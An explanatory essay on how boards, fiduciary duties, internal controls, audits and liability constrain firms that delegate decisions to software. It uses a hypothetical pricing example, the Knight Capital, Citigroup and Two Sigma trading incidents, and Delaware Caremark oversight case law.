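# How far boards, fiduciary duties, audits and liability constrain firms that delegate decisions to algorithms

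## What governance tools assume about who decides

Corporate governance is the law and practice that determine who runs a company, in whose interest, and who answers when the company does harm. Its main tools are boards of directors, directors' legal duties, internal controls, audits and liability. Lawmakers and judges shaped most of these tools when people made a company's decisions. Software now makes some of those decisions, such as setting prices, placing trades, screening loan applications and choosing what social network users see. The question is how far tools built around human decision-makers still constrain a firm that delegates decisions to software.

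### Who runs a company

A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and owe damages, but it can act only through others. Shareholders invest in the company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, the board appoints officers such as the chief executive, and the officers hire employees and tell them what they may decide. Each level delegates authority to the one below, which should report back to it.

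The usual reference point is the law of Delaware, where about two-thirds of publicly traded American companies are incorporated, according to an older count in Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law*. Under Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company or directs those who do. Every director must be a "natural person" (a human being), and the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason. Neither that section nor the next one, on officers, reserves any particular business decision below the board for a human. A sales manager who used to set prices can install a program to set them under the authority delegated from the board.

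### The tools

*Fiduciary duty* is the legal duty of directors and officers to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders. Care means informing oneself before deciding. Loyalty means acting in good faith and putting the company's interests ahead of one's own. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a guide to the state's company law, directors also may not have the company break the law for profit, and they must make a good-faith effort to monitor its compliance. Lawyers call this duty to monitor the duty of oversight, or the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. Judges apply fiduciary duties after the event, often in a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf against its directors or officers. A judge can order a director to pay damages personally.

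The *business judgment rule* limits all of this. Delaware judges presume that a board decision was proper and will not second-guess it, even if it turned out badly, so long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest and the board acted with due care and in good faith. A board breaches its duty of care only through gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A company's charter may also free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though never for disloyalty. *Ownership and Trust* (2025) describes the rule as a kind of exchange, in which board members must fully own their decisions and judges in return leave those decisions alone. The paper argues that this does not rule out "black-box" AI, whose inner workings its users cannot inspect, as an aid to a board.

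When judges do examine care, they ask how long the directors had the papers, which ones they read, how critically they read them and whether they took expert advice. These questions all concern how people deliberate. The Delaware statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, officers, employees, board committees and carefully chosen experts, but it does not list software. A director who relies on a program's output would presumably have to treat it as a company record or point to the person who presented it.

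An *internal control* is a rule, check or automatic limit inside the firm meant to prevent or catch errors and breaches, such as a second signature on large payments or a cap on the size of a trade. Managers apply it before or during a transaction. The immediate sanction is a blocked transaction. An employee who evades the control may lose their job, and in regulated industries the regulator can fine a firm whose controls were inadequate.

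An *audit* is an examination by someone independent of the firm, against stated criteria, that ends in a reported opinion. It usually covers a past period, often a year. Auditors cannot punish anyone, but they can issue an unfavourable opinion, which lenders, investors and regulators may act on.

*Liability* is the obligation to pay for harm or to bear a penalty for breaking the law. Injured parties, regulators or prosecutors invoke it afterwards, and courts can order damages, fines or changes in conduct. Companies have traditionally answered for what their employees do in the course of their work. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis warned (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019) that doctrines which equate corporate misconduct with employee misconduct will increasingly shield companies from liability as programs replace employees. But Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority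 (FCA), said the FCA would hold bosses responsible under existing rules as banks adopt AI agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Those rules include the senior managers regime, which makes named executives answerable for parts of the business.

### Three degrees of delegation

A *delegated decision* is a choice that software makes or effectively settles, within limits people set, without a person deciding the individual case. Engineers have long graded automation by level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and uses a five-level scale by Feng and colleagues. For company law, three levels are enough: software advises, software decides unless someone stops it, or software decides alone.

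A hypothetical chain of hardware shops uses a program that calculates a price for each item from suppliers' costs and rivals' prices. A typing error in a supplier's file lists the chain's cost for an electric drill as $8 instead of $80, and the program calculates a new price of $9, down from $110.

- **Software advises.** The program sends the pricing manager a list of suggestions, and nothing changes until she enters a price herself. She knows what drills cost and leaves the old price in place.
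- **Software decides unless stopped.** A list of 300 new prices arrives at eight and takes effect at nine, except for those she rejects. This is an auto-accept setting. She has twelve seconds for each price, and she has seen a hundred such lists with nothing wrong in them.
- **Software decides alone.** The program changes prices all day under a rule that it may never sell below cost plus ten per cent. The $9 price passes, because the rule uses the same faulty cost. The manager reads a weekly report the following Monday, by which time the chain has sold 200 drills at a loss of $71 each, or $14,200.

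Advice and delegated decisions are not always easy to tell apart. A manager who accepts every suggestion without looking has delegated the decision, whatever her job description says. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) includes in its scale a level at which the software asks for approval only at risky or failed steps, and it lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem at that level. Parties to the litigation over RealPage's rent-setting software have also disputed how freely landlords could refuse its recommendations.

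The Bank of England and the FCA asked financial firms about AI agents for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 80% of the firms that answered the detailed questions used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within preset rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The 46% matters more here than the 2% because an agent that acts within preset rules can settle the individual case, which makes its choice a delegated decision even if nobody would call the agent autonomous. The stakes seem modest so far, since no more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one of the sensitive tasks, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. The questions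 were about AI agents, so the figures may well leave out older programs that trade or set prices by formula.

### Four conditions for control

People control a delegated decision when someone knows what the system is doing in time to act, has the power to stop or change it, and has a reason to do so. The hardware chain's manager always had the power and a reason to correct the drill's price. With auto-accept she had too little time to notice the error, and when the program decided alone she learned of it a week late. If her bonus had depended on the number of items sold, she might have noticed the $9 price on the first morning and left it unchanged.

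Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reached a similar list by combining work in psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if the person has causal power over it, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power excludes what they call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. They treat time pressure as undermining knowledge and, in extreme cases, power. For companies it makes sense to list timing separately, because an accurate report can reach the board months late. Their self-control condition includes staying attentive during dull work, which the four-part test used here counts under knowledge, because someone who has stopped looking does not know what the system is doing. They also stress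 that effectiveness comes in degrees and that the amount needed varies with the setting, which is also true of control in a firm.

Control is harder for a company than for a lone overseer because different people may meet different conditions for it. An engineer may have the knowledge, a compliance officer the reason to act, and the board the power. Even when all four conditions are met somewhere in the company, nobody controls the system unless the knowledge reaches a person who can act on it. Anyone investigating an incident therefore has to ask which condition failed, for whom, and whether the software or the people around it caused the failure.

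### The argument and the objections to it

The case for thinking that delegation strains corporate governance is short:

1. Governance tools work only if the four conditions for control hold.
2. Delegating decisions to software can weaken each of the four.
3. Delegation can therefore weaken the tools.

Governance tools depend on people who know about a problem and can act on it. Directors cannot respond to a risk that nobody has reported to them. An alert has no effect if nobody reads it, and an auditor's criticism changes little if no one at the firm can alter the system. The threat of damages deters only people who can act differently and would feel the loss.

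The first premise needs an amendment for automatic limits. Where a firm relies on them, the four conditions have to hold when people set and review the limits, but not at the moment of each decision. A rule that rejects any price change of more than 30% would have blocked the $9 drill at once without any manager knowing, and no manager could do as well where software acts in fractions of a second. At the brokerage Knight Capital in 2012, faulty software sent unwanted orders into the stock market for about 45 minutes before people stopped it. But a limit works because someone foresaw that kind of error, chose a sensible number and had the authority to impose it. The rule of cost plus ten per cent was also an automatic limit, and it did not block the drill.

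A more radical objection is that human control is not worth protecting. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) predicts that the need for oversight by directors will erode as machines come to do more tasks, including monitoring, better than people. It also notes that some commentators think human oversight creates more problems than benefits. Research reviewed by Sterz and colleagues gives them some support, finding that people miss errors in systems they have come to trust and, in other settings, override correct outputs. These findings are a good reason to doubt that adding a human approver improves each decision. They are a weaker argument against human control over the system as a whole, because even a very accurate pricing program needs someone to notice if the most profitable price is illegal.

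Evidence that delegation weakens the four conditions is uneven. On knowledge, the Bank of England's 2024 survey found that 46% of firms had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, largely because outside suppliers had built it, while 84% of the firms using AI had named a person accountable for it. By 2026, DIGIT reported, 94% had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half periodic reviews. On timing, Rusu named the pace at which agents act as the main source of new risk. Firms may have less power over software they rent, since they can often switch it off but not change how it works. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms in the 2026 survey rated highly material. The evidence on reasons to act comes from a laboratory experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those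 without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This evidence is the weakest of the four because feelings in an experiment are only an indirect guide to conduct in a firm.

The best reply is that software leaves better records than people do. A human manager's reasons for a price in March may be lost by June, whereas a program can log every input and change. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Corporate Governance Paradigm for the AI Revolution* (2025) claims that opaque systems make it impossible to judge whether directors acted responsibly, which seems too strong. Pierluigi Matera, a professor of corporate law, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI makes good faith harder to demonstrate but gives courts richer records from which to assess it, under an unchanged legal standard.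 In the hardware chain, the log would show the faulty cost, the minute it arrived and each sale that followed. That helps auditors and courts, who review decisions afterwards, but it did not help the manager that Monday. Matera also points out that AI systems increasingly filter which risks reach the board, and a full log is of little use to directors who have no reason to ask for it.

Delegation may strengthen control in some respects. Armour and Eidenmüller (2020), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, expect AI to reduce agency costs, the losses a firm suffers when the people who work for it serve their own ends. A pricing program does not take bribes or hide poor results to protect a bonus. But they also expect oversight to become harder at the top of the firm, which increases legal risk there. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably differs from firm to firm.

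When a governance tool fails in a firm that uses algorithms, the algorithm may not be the reason. The business judgment rule and the charter clauses that excuse carelessness protected passive boards long before firms used software to set prices. To blame the failure on delegating decisions to an algorithm, one has to show that the same tool would have worked if a person had made them.

### Limits of the evidence

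Most of what outsiders know in detail about delegated decisions comes from enforcement orders, court files and leaked documents, which exist because something went wrong or someone alleged that it did. A pricing program that runs for ten years without trouble leaves no such record, and neither does an automatic limit that blocks a bad order, so failures are over-represented. Twenty documented failures would be alarming among a hundred deployments but negligible among a million, and nobody knows how many uneventful deployments there are. Some failures also stay hidden because customers never learn that they overpaid or the firm settles in private, so the documented cases could make failure look either more or less common than it is.

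The records also differ in weight. A complaint gives one side's allegations, a settlement often leaves them untested, and a person who leaks documents chooses which ones to release. Findings after a trial are stronger evidence, but they are rare.

A well-documented case can show, step by step, how a control failed, and one clear case is enough to establish that delegation can weaken a governance tool. It doesn't show how often this happens, and surveys only partly fill this gap. The 2026 British survey drew responses from 196 firms, of which 105 answered the detailed questions about agents, and the regulators presented the results as evidence about the participating firms only. Those firms were describing themselves, and the figures on agents count deployments, not errors.

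## Internal controls in automated trading

When trading software goes wrong, regulators sometimes publish a minute-by-minute account of what each internal control did. *Hard blocks* are automatic limits that the person placing an order cannot override, while *soft blocks* are warnings that the person can dismiss. Other controls are screens and messages that work only if somebody is watching. The published accounts make it possible to test the common claim that hard blocks constrain software better than human supervision does.

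### The market access rule

A broker with market access can send orders directly to a stock exchange, for itself or for its customers. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5 to make these brokers control the risks. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital threshold, orders of an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must review how well the controls work at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule and that the review took place.

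The SEC lets each broker choose its own thresholds as long as they are "appropriate", and a large loss does not in itself prove a breach. The broker must keep the financial limits under its own direct and exclusive control, so customers cannot raise them.

The annual review and the chief executive's certification depend on people, unlike the limits themselves. During the review, someone should discover any limit that is missing or too loose. The certification gives the chief executive a personal reason to ask about the review. *Market Access Rule*, guidance for American brokers from the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, treats periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the certification. Without good tests, the chief executive can rely only on what subordinates believe.

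### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its main systems was a router called SMARS, which split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the router's failure to 2003.

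That year Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anything activated the old code after that, it would send child orders indefinitely.

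In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. An order with the flag would run the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

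Between about 8:01 and the market open at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

After the market opened, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders with Power Peg and kept sending child orders for each one. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but this information did not reach the router. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

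Knight had automatic checks on orders before they reached the router, but it had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The router's price cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including these 212. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit. If the positions had grown evenly, they would have passed that limit in about a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

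That left a risk screen called PMON, which according to the SEC "relied entirely on human monitoring". It gave no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so viewers had to remember them. It also fell behind when volumes were high. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account held trades from several sources.

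Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technologists looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Further customer orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that this made the problem worse but did not quantify the additional loss.

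The chief executive had signed the annual certificate in March 2012. The SEC ruled it defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements, also believing that Knight complied. But even a correctly worded certificate would have been false, and the reviews behind the certificate mattered more than its wording. In its first assessment, Knight's compliance department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Neither that assessment nor the later reviews considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

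Knight could have found the gap in October 2011, when one of its desks used test data to quote live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that desk's system but did not consider whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. In 2013 it settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings. It paid a $12 million penalty, far less than the later error had already cost it, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) announced that this was the first enforcement action under the rule.

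Much of this had little to do with algorithms. People in any kind of firm forget steps, ignore routine e-mails and sign what their colleagues have signed. But a clerk who misunderstood 212 orders could not have made about 1,500 trades a second. PMON, a screen that people watched, might have been adequate for human traders, whose mistakes take longer to build up, so it is fair to say that delegation defeated that control. The missing second check, however, would have been a weakness at any speed. Knight also knew how to build the automatic stop it lacked, since one of its trading groups already had a shutdown for certain strategies that exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

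### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Within a quarter of an hour, one mistaken order at Citigroup's London broker encountered hard blocks, soft blocks and human monitors. The FCA investigated, as did the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of shares to hedge the risk of a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. This created orders worth $444 billion in 349 stocks.

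The trader checked the value in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index's price. A data feed was down that morning, so the system substituted a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a single pop-up presented 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) records that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without reading the whole list. One soft warning was meant to catch baskets worth more than $100 million, but because of the missing data it showed a message that it could not find the basket's value. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion.

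The FCA's figures show how far the orders got.

| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order system cancelled some | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept some, owing to missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended some after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
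| The rest could still trade when the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The law firm Linklaters says automated systems blocked 95% of the order and manual controls missed the remaining 5%. That is about right, though the trader's choice of algorithm, which was not a control, also limited the sales. The algorithm spreads its selling over the day, so it had sold only a small part of the basket when the order ended.

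Citigroup's monitoring teams performed badly. The team that monitored orders from the bank's own desks was on scheduled leave that morning, a British public holiday, and had handed over to a desk that normally looked after outside clients. The trading system sent 284 alerts about very large orders, and the covering desk did not escalate any of them. While prices fell, its staff were calling other desks and reading the newswires to find out why. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out nearly all the relevant alerts. It e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, got no answer, and wrote again four hours later. The trader, who knew what the position should have been, had already noticed an odd figure on a risk screen at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10.

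The hard blocks had gaps as well. Since 2013, Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had blocked baskets above a set total value. By 2022 that limit was $4 billion, which would have cancelled the entire $444 billion order, but nobody had introduced it in London. London did block individual orders above $2 billion, but this limit was too high, as the 291 orders that got past the first system averaged about $670 million each. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had loosened it from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the incident. Citigroup could evidently have fixed these controls earlier, since within eleven days of the error it had added the basket limit, cut the $2 billion limit to $250 million and restored the 5% threshold.

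Citigroup knew about some of the weaknesses in its trading controls, which the PRA and the firm's own risk and compliance staff had repeatedly criticised since 2018. Internal auditors examined the desk's business that year and tested 19 controls, 16 of them manual. They judged four to be badly designed but all 19 to be operating effectively. That last finding has the same weakness as Knight's review, because testing existing controls cannot reveal which ones are missing. The PRA accepted that Citigroup had fixed a large majority of the issues its auditors and compliance staff raised over the following four years.

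The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's case was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024).

At Citigroup, a person set the wrong amount to sell, and the algorithm decided only when and in what portions to sell it. The case is therefore weaker evidence than Knight about the dangers of delegation, but better evidence about controls, because the same order tested several kinds of them.

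### Two Sigma's unlocked models

Knight's and Citigroup's errors were large and became visible within minutes, but the damage built up slowly at Two Sigma, an American investment manager that uses computer models to choose trades for its clients. Staff had identified a weakness in how the firm protected its models by 2019, but the firm did not fix it until 2023. In the meantime, an employee made unapproved changes to 14 live models, which led the firm to make investments it would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected clients and funds and paid a $90 million penalty in a January 2025 settlement with the SEC.

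Prosecutors later criminally charged the employee. The law firm Foley reports that the indictment includes fraud and money laundering, and that he allegedly spent part of his pay on a multimillion-dollar Manhattan apartment. After the firm found the first changes to the models, he allegedly altered the models again to hide them.

Two Sigma needed a lock on its models, so that nobody could change a live one without someone else's approval. A cap on order size would not have helped, because trades can be ordinary in size and price and still be the wrong trades. The lock is also an automatic limit, but it restricts the people who configure the software rather than the trades.

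This case qualifies Armour and Eidenmüller's expectation that AI will reduce agency costs. The person who sets a model's parameters may still have a bonus to protect, and a single altered parameter can affect every later trade. Delegation to the model extended the effects of the tampering, but it does not explain why a known weakness stayed open for about four years. The same failure could have occurred without an algorithm. Officers who ignore warnings of such a weakness may also face a claim under the duty of oversight.

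### The FCA's review of ten firms

British trading firms must follow RTS 6, a set of technical standards that Britain kept from European Union law. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, it requires firms to test algorithms under extreme but plausible market conditions and to assess their own compliance every year. Firms must also have a *kill switch* that can withdraw all unexecuted orders at once. Compliance staff must understand, at least in general terms, how the firm's algorithms work.

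For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA examined ten firms of different sizes that trade on their own account. It found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten. Many ran these controls on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. The firms introduced new algorithms slowly, with small pilot trades that staff examined closely, and most kept a complete inventory of the algorithms they ran. At some firms, compliance staff had strong technical knowledge and challenged the developers before an algorithm went live.

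Some compliance staff did not understand well how pre-trade and post-trade controls worked, and some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for those controls. Some firms that used other companies' algorithms had a limited understanding of how the suppliers had developed them. Some boards received no information about which algorithms their firms had deployed.

The FCA did not say how many of the ten firms in its sample it meant by "some". It relied on the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, a data request and meetings. These are reasonable ways to check whether a firm has limits, but less reliable for checking whether those limits would work. Knight's staff had also relied on their own documents and discussions when they concluded in 2011 that the firm satisfied the American rule.

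Hard limits are now standard in automated trading, and the weak point is the people who should question them. If no one outside the trading team understands the limits, no one is in a position to ask why a temporary setting from March 2020 is still in place in May 2022. This does not mean that a board needs to approve every algorithm, and in a small firm the directors may know a good deal without a formal report.

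The FCA's follow-up was light. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, it used attestations with two of the ten firms. An attestation is a firm's formal assurance that it will fix a problem or has done so. By September 2025 the FCA had made no further requests for data.

### Naming a responsible manager

Britain addresses unclear responsibility through the Senior Managers regime. Regulators must approve the people who hold a financial firm's most senior posts, and each of them has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager personally for not having taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Unlike the American certificate, which a chief executive signs once a year, this responsibility applies all year and doesn't depend on anyone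 having signed anything about a particular control.

Of the four conditions for control, the regime gives managers a reason to act but does not by itself give them knowledge. A manager who fears a fine has good reason to ask what the limits are, but also to collect reassuring paperwork that will later look like evidence of reasonable steps. Some firms in the FCA's review applied the regime by requiring a senior manager to approve every change to an algorithm, however small. This creates a clear record, but if there are many changes, approval could become as automatic as the Citigroup trader's click.

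It is harder to establish whether the regime changes conduct. It applied to Citigroup's London broker throughout the years in which the PRA kept finding fault with the broker's trading controls. It also applied to the ten firms in the FCA's review, some of which had still not recorded who was responsible for their controls. Naming managers is therefore not enough to ensure good controls. The regime may still have some effect, because the same firms might have been more careless without it. Measuring that effect would require comparing similar firms inside and outside the regime, or the same firms before and after it began.

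### AI and the rules of 2026

In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA 2026) published non-binding guidance for the national authorities that supervise algorithmic trading in the EU. It covers pre-trade controls, governance, testing, outsourcing and the use of AI. The law firm CMS reports in its summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, that ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended. Linklaters connects the guidance with the 2022 Nordic flash crash, the Citigroup incident.

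EU trading rules do not mention AI. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, ESMA nevertheless expects firms to consider in their annual self-assessments how AI influences their trading algorithms. Linklaters adds that firms should be able to explain AI's effect on the algorithms' decisions, which will probably be harder. A firm can apply a hard limit, such as a cap on order value, without knowing why the software chose the order. This is a large part of the appeal of hard limits for systems that nobody fully understands.

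AI agents also trade for individuals, who have no compliance department. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* reported in August 2026 that an AI trading bot had sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, and that users are responsible for such errors. A cap on single payments would be the obvious safeguard, and it would not depend on how intelligent the software is. New York's basket limit offered Citigroup the same remedy.

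### Hard limits against human supervision

The Knight and Citigroup cases support the claim well for sudden errors in order size. Knight had no automatic limit between its router and the market that could have stopped the orders, and the people watching did not stop them for 45 minutes. At Citigroup, automatic controls stopped most of the order, while two teams of monitors stopped none of it. Regulators thought a basket limit would have stopped the rest, which follows directly, since the order was for $444 billion and the limit would have been $4 billion.

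The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, however. Knight gave its staff a screen without alerts or limits. Citigroup put 711 warnings in a window with room for 18, and a post on its monitoring desk stayed vacant for a year, although the bank had tried to fill it. Linklaters suggests that the design of the pop-up may have trained traders to click through it. These cases show that hard limits work better than badly designed supervision. It is less certain how hard limits would compare with one clear alert, sent to a person with a stop button and instructions to use it. At Knight's speed, though, even a response within a minute would have come after tens of thousands of trades.

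A hard limit also fails to stop harmful trades that fall within it. New York's basket limit would have blocked the $444 billion order, but a basket of $1.4 billion, the amount whose sale coincided with the fall in European share prices, would have passed. Two Sigma's altered models could have traded within any sensible cap. Every threshold is a compromise, because a tight limit blocks legitimate trades as well as mistakes. Citigroup's staff had an understandable reason to loosen the price control in 2020, but the firm set no date by which someone had to review it.

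Blocking an order can also cause losses. In May 2018, the PRA found, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange automatically rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and got the first part, 2 million shares, into the closing auction. They did not see the rejected sale until the auction was over. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit had worked as intended, but staff resubmitted part of the purchase without knowing that the sale had also been rejected.

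## The board's duty of oversight

Some boards in the FCA's review heard nothing about their firms' algorithms. If a Delaware company's board hears nothing and the company then breaks the law, its shareholders can bring a derivative suit claiming that the directors breached their duty of oversight. To win, the shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, which is very hard.

### The test

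In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court described two ways directors can breach the duty of oversight. Either they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or they set up such a system and then "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations". Claims of the second kind usually rest on red flags, which are warnings that the directors received and allegedly ignored. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's ruling in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2026) quotes this test and adds a more extreme variant, in which directors deliberately have the company break the law for profit.

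Bad faith here means "intentional dereliction of duty" or "conscious disregard for one's responsibilities". The directors must know that they are not doing their job, so even gross negligence is not enough. A board may have acted in bad faith if it read a report of falsified inspections and did nothing, but ordering the wrong remedy would be careless at worst. Directors seldom admit to such knowledge, so judges infer it from the circumstances. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) lists some of these, including how central the risk was to the business, how past warnings related to the later problem and how clear the legal obligation was.

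The duty mainly concerns breaches of law. Zurn cites a 2022 ruling in which the court said that no Delaware case had yet held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk. If a Delaware company's directors ignored warnings about its trading software, a loss like Knight Capital's would probably not support a claim by itself, but a breach of the market access rule might. The hardware chain takes a business risk if it sells drills too cheaply, but a legal one if it agrees prices with a rival.

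### From Caremark to McDonald's

In the 1996 *Caremark* case, which concerned a health-care company, the judge, William Allen, called the oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff (Ervine, 2026, *Duty of Oversight*). Ten years later, *Stone* made good faith part of the duty of loyalty, but the directors in that case won. Their bank, AmSouth, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions, but it had a reporting system and no red flag had reached the board.

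In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder suit proceed after a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. *Stockholder Suit Against Blue Bell Revived* (Pusey, 2019) reports that the complaint supported an inference that the board had "failed to implement any system" to monitor food safety. Lawyers took from this that a board must have its own way of following the risks most central to the business, which courts call "mission critical", even if managers are already dealing with them.

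The first Boeing suit applied the same idea to aircraft safety. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that after the first crash the directors did not promptly seek information about it, even when a newspaper blamed serious engineering defects. The board did not hold a mandatory discussion until December, about two months after the crash, and even then did not focus on safety, according to Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. Zurn, who also heard this case, allowed the claim to proceed in 2021. The parties settled for $237.5 million and reforms that included a board committee on aerospace safety.

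In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers. Shareholders of McDonald's alleged that an officer had let a culture of sexual harassment develop and then ignored red flags about it. CCH's *Corporate and commercial case law 2023 in review* reports that the court refused to dismiss the claim, partly because officers are closer to a company's daily work than directors are. The extension matters for decisions delegated to algorithms because the officers in charge of compliance or technology are more likely than the board to hear that a program is going wrong.

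### What a claim must get past

A claim must meet several requirements before a judge hears evidence about the directors' conduct. A derivative claim belongs to the company, so the board would normally decide whether to bring it. Shareholders who want to sue without asking the board must show that asking would be futile. In the second Boeing suit, shareholders argued that it would be futile because more than half of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. The court examines this question separately for each claim and each director, and it requires specific facts.

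Shareholders have to find those facts with limited access to the company's records, and mostly see only minutes and board papers. They can inspect some records before suing, but they generally cannot use the wider disclosure available in ordinary litigation to show futility, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Court Bars Discovery to Support Demand Futility*. Law360's *Del. Justices Back Trade Desk In Nevada Records Fight* reports that in June 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court agreed that The Trade Desk did not have to hand over directors' e-mails in a dispute about its move to Nevada.

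Meeting minutes that lack detail can weaken directors' defense in court. In 2023, a judge allowed claims against Walmart's directors and officers to proceed, drawing inferences against them because the minutes did not describe the substance of relevant discussions, according to *Chancery Rejects Dismissal of Caremark Claims Against Walmart's Officers and Directors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

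The *exculpation clause*, a charter provision that protects directors from damages for carelessness, also limits oversight claims. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) explains that the clause covers ordinary failures of oversight, and that only a sustained or conscious failure amounting to bad faith falls outside it. A shareholder who proves only that the board was grossly negligent about a pricing program therefore gets no damages from directors with such a clause.

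Finally, section 141(e) of the Delaware statute protects directors who rely in good faith on others. A board that knows nothing about machine learning can rely on a compliance officer who understands it. Matera warns in *Algorithmic Oversight* that this protection does not cover blind reliance, so directors should periodically reconsider whether their trust is still reasonable.

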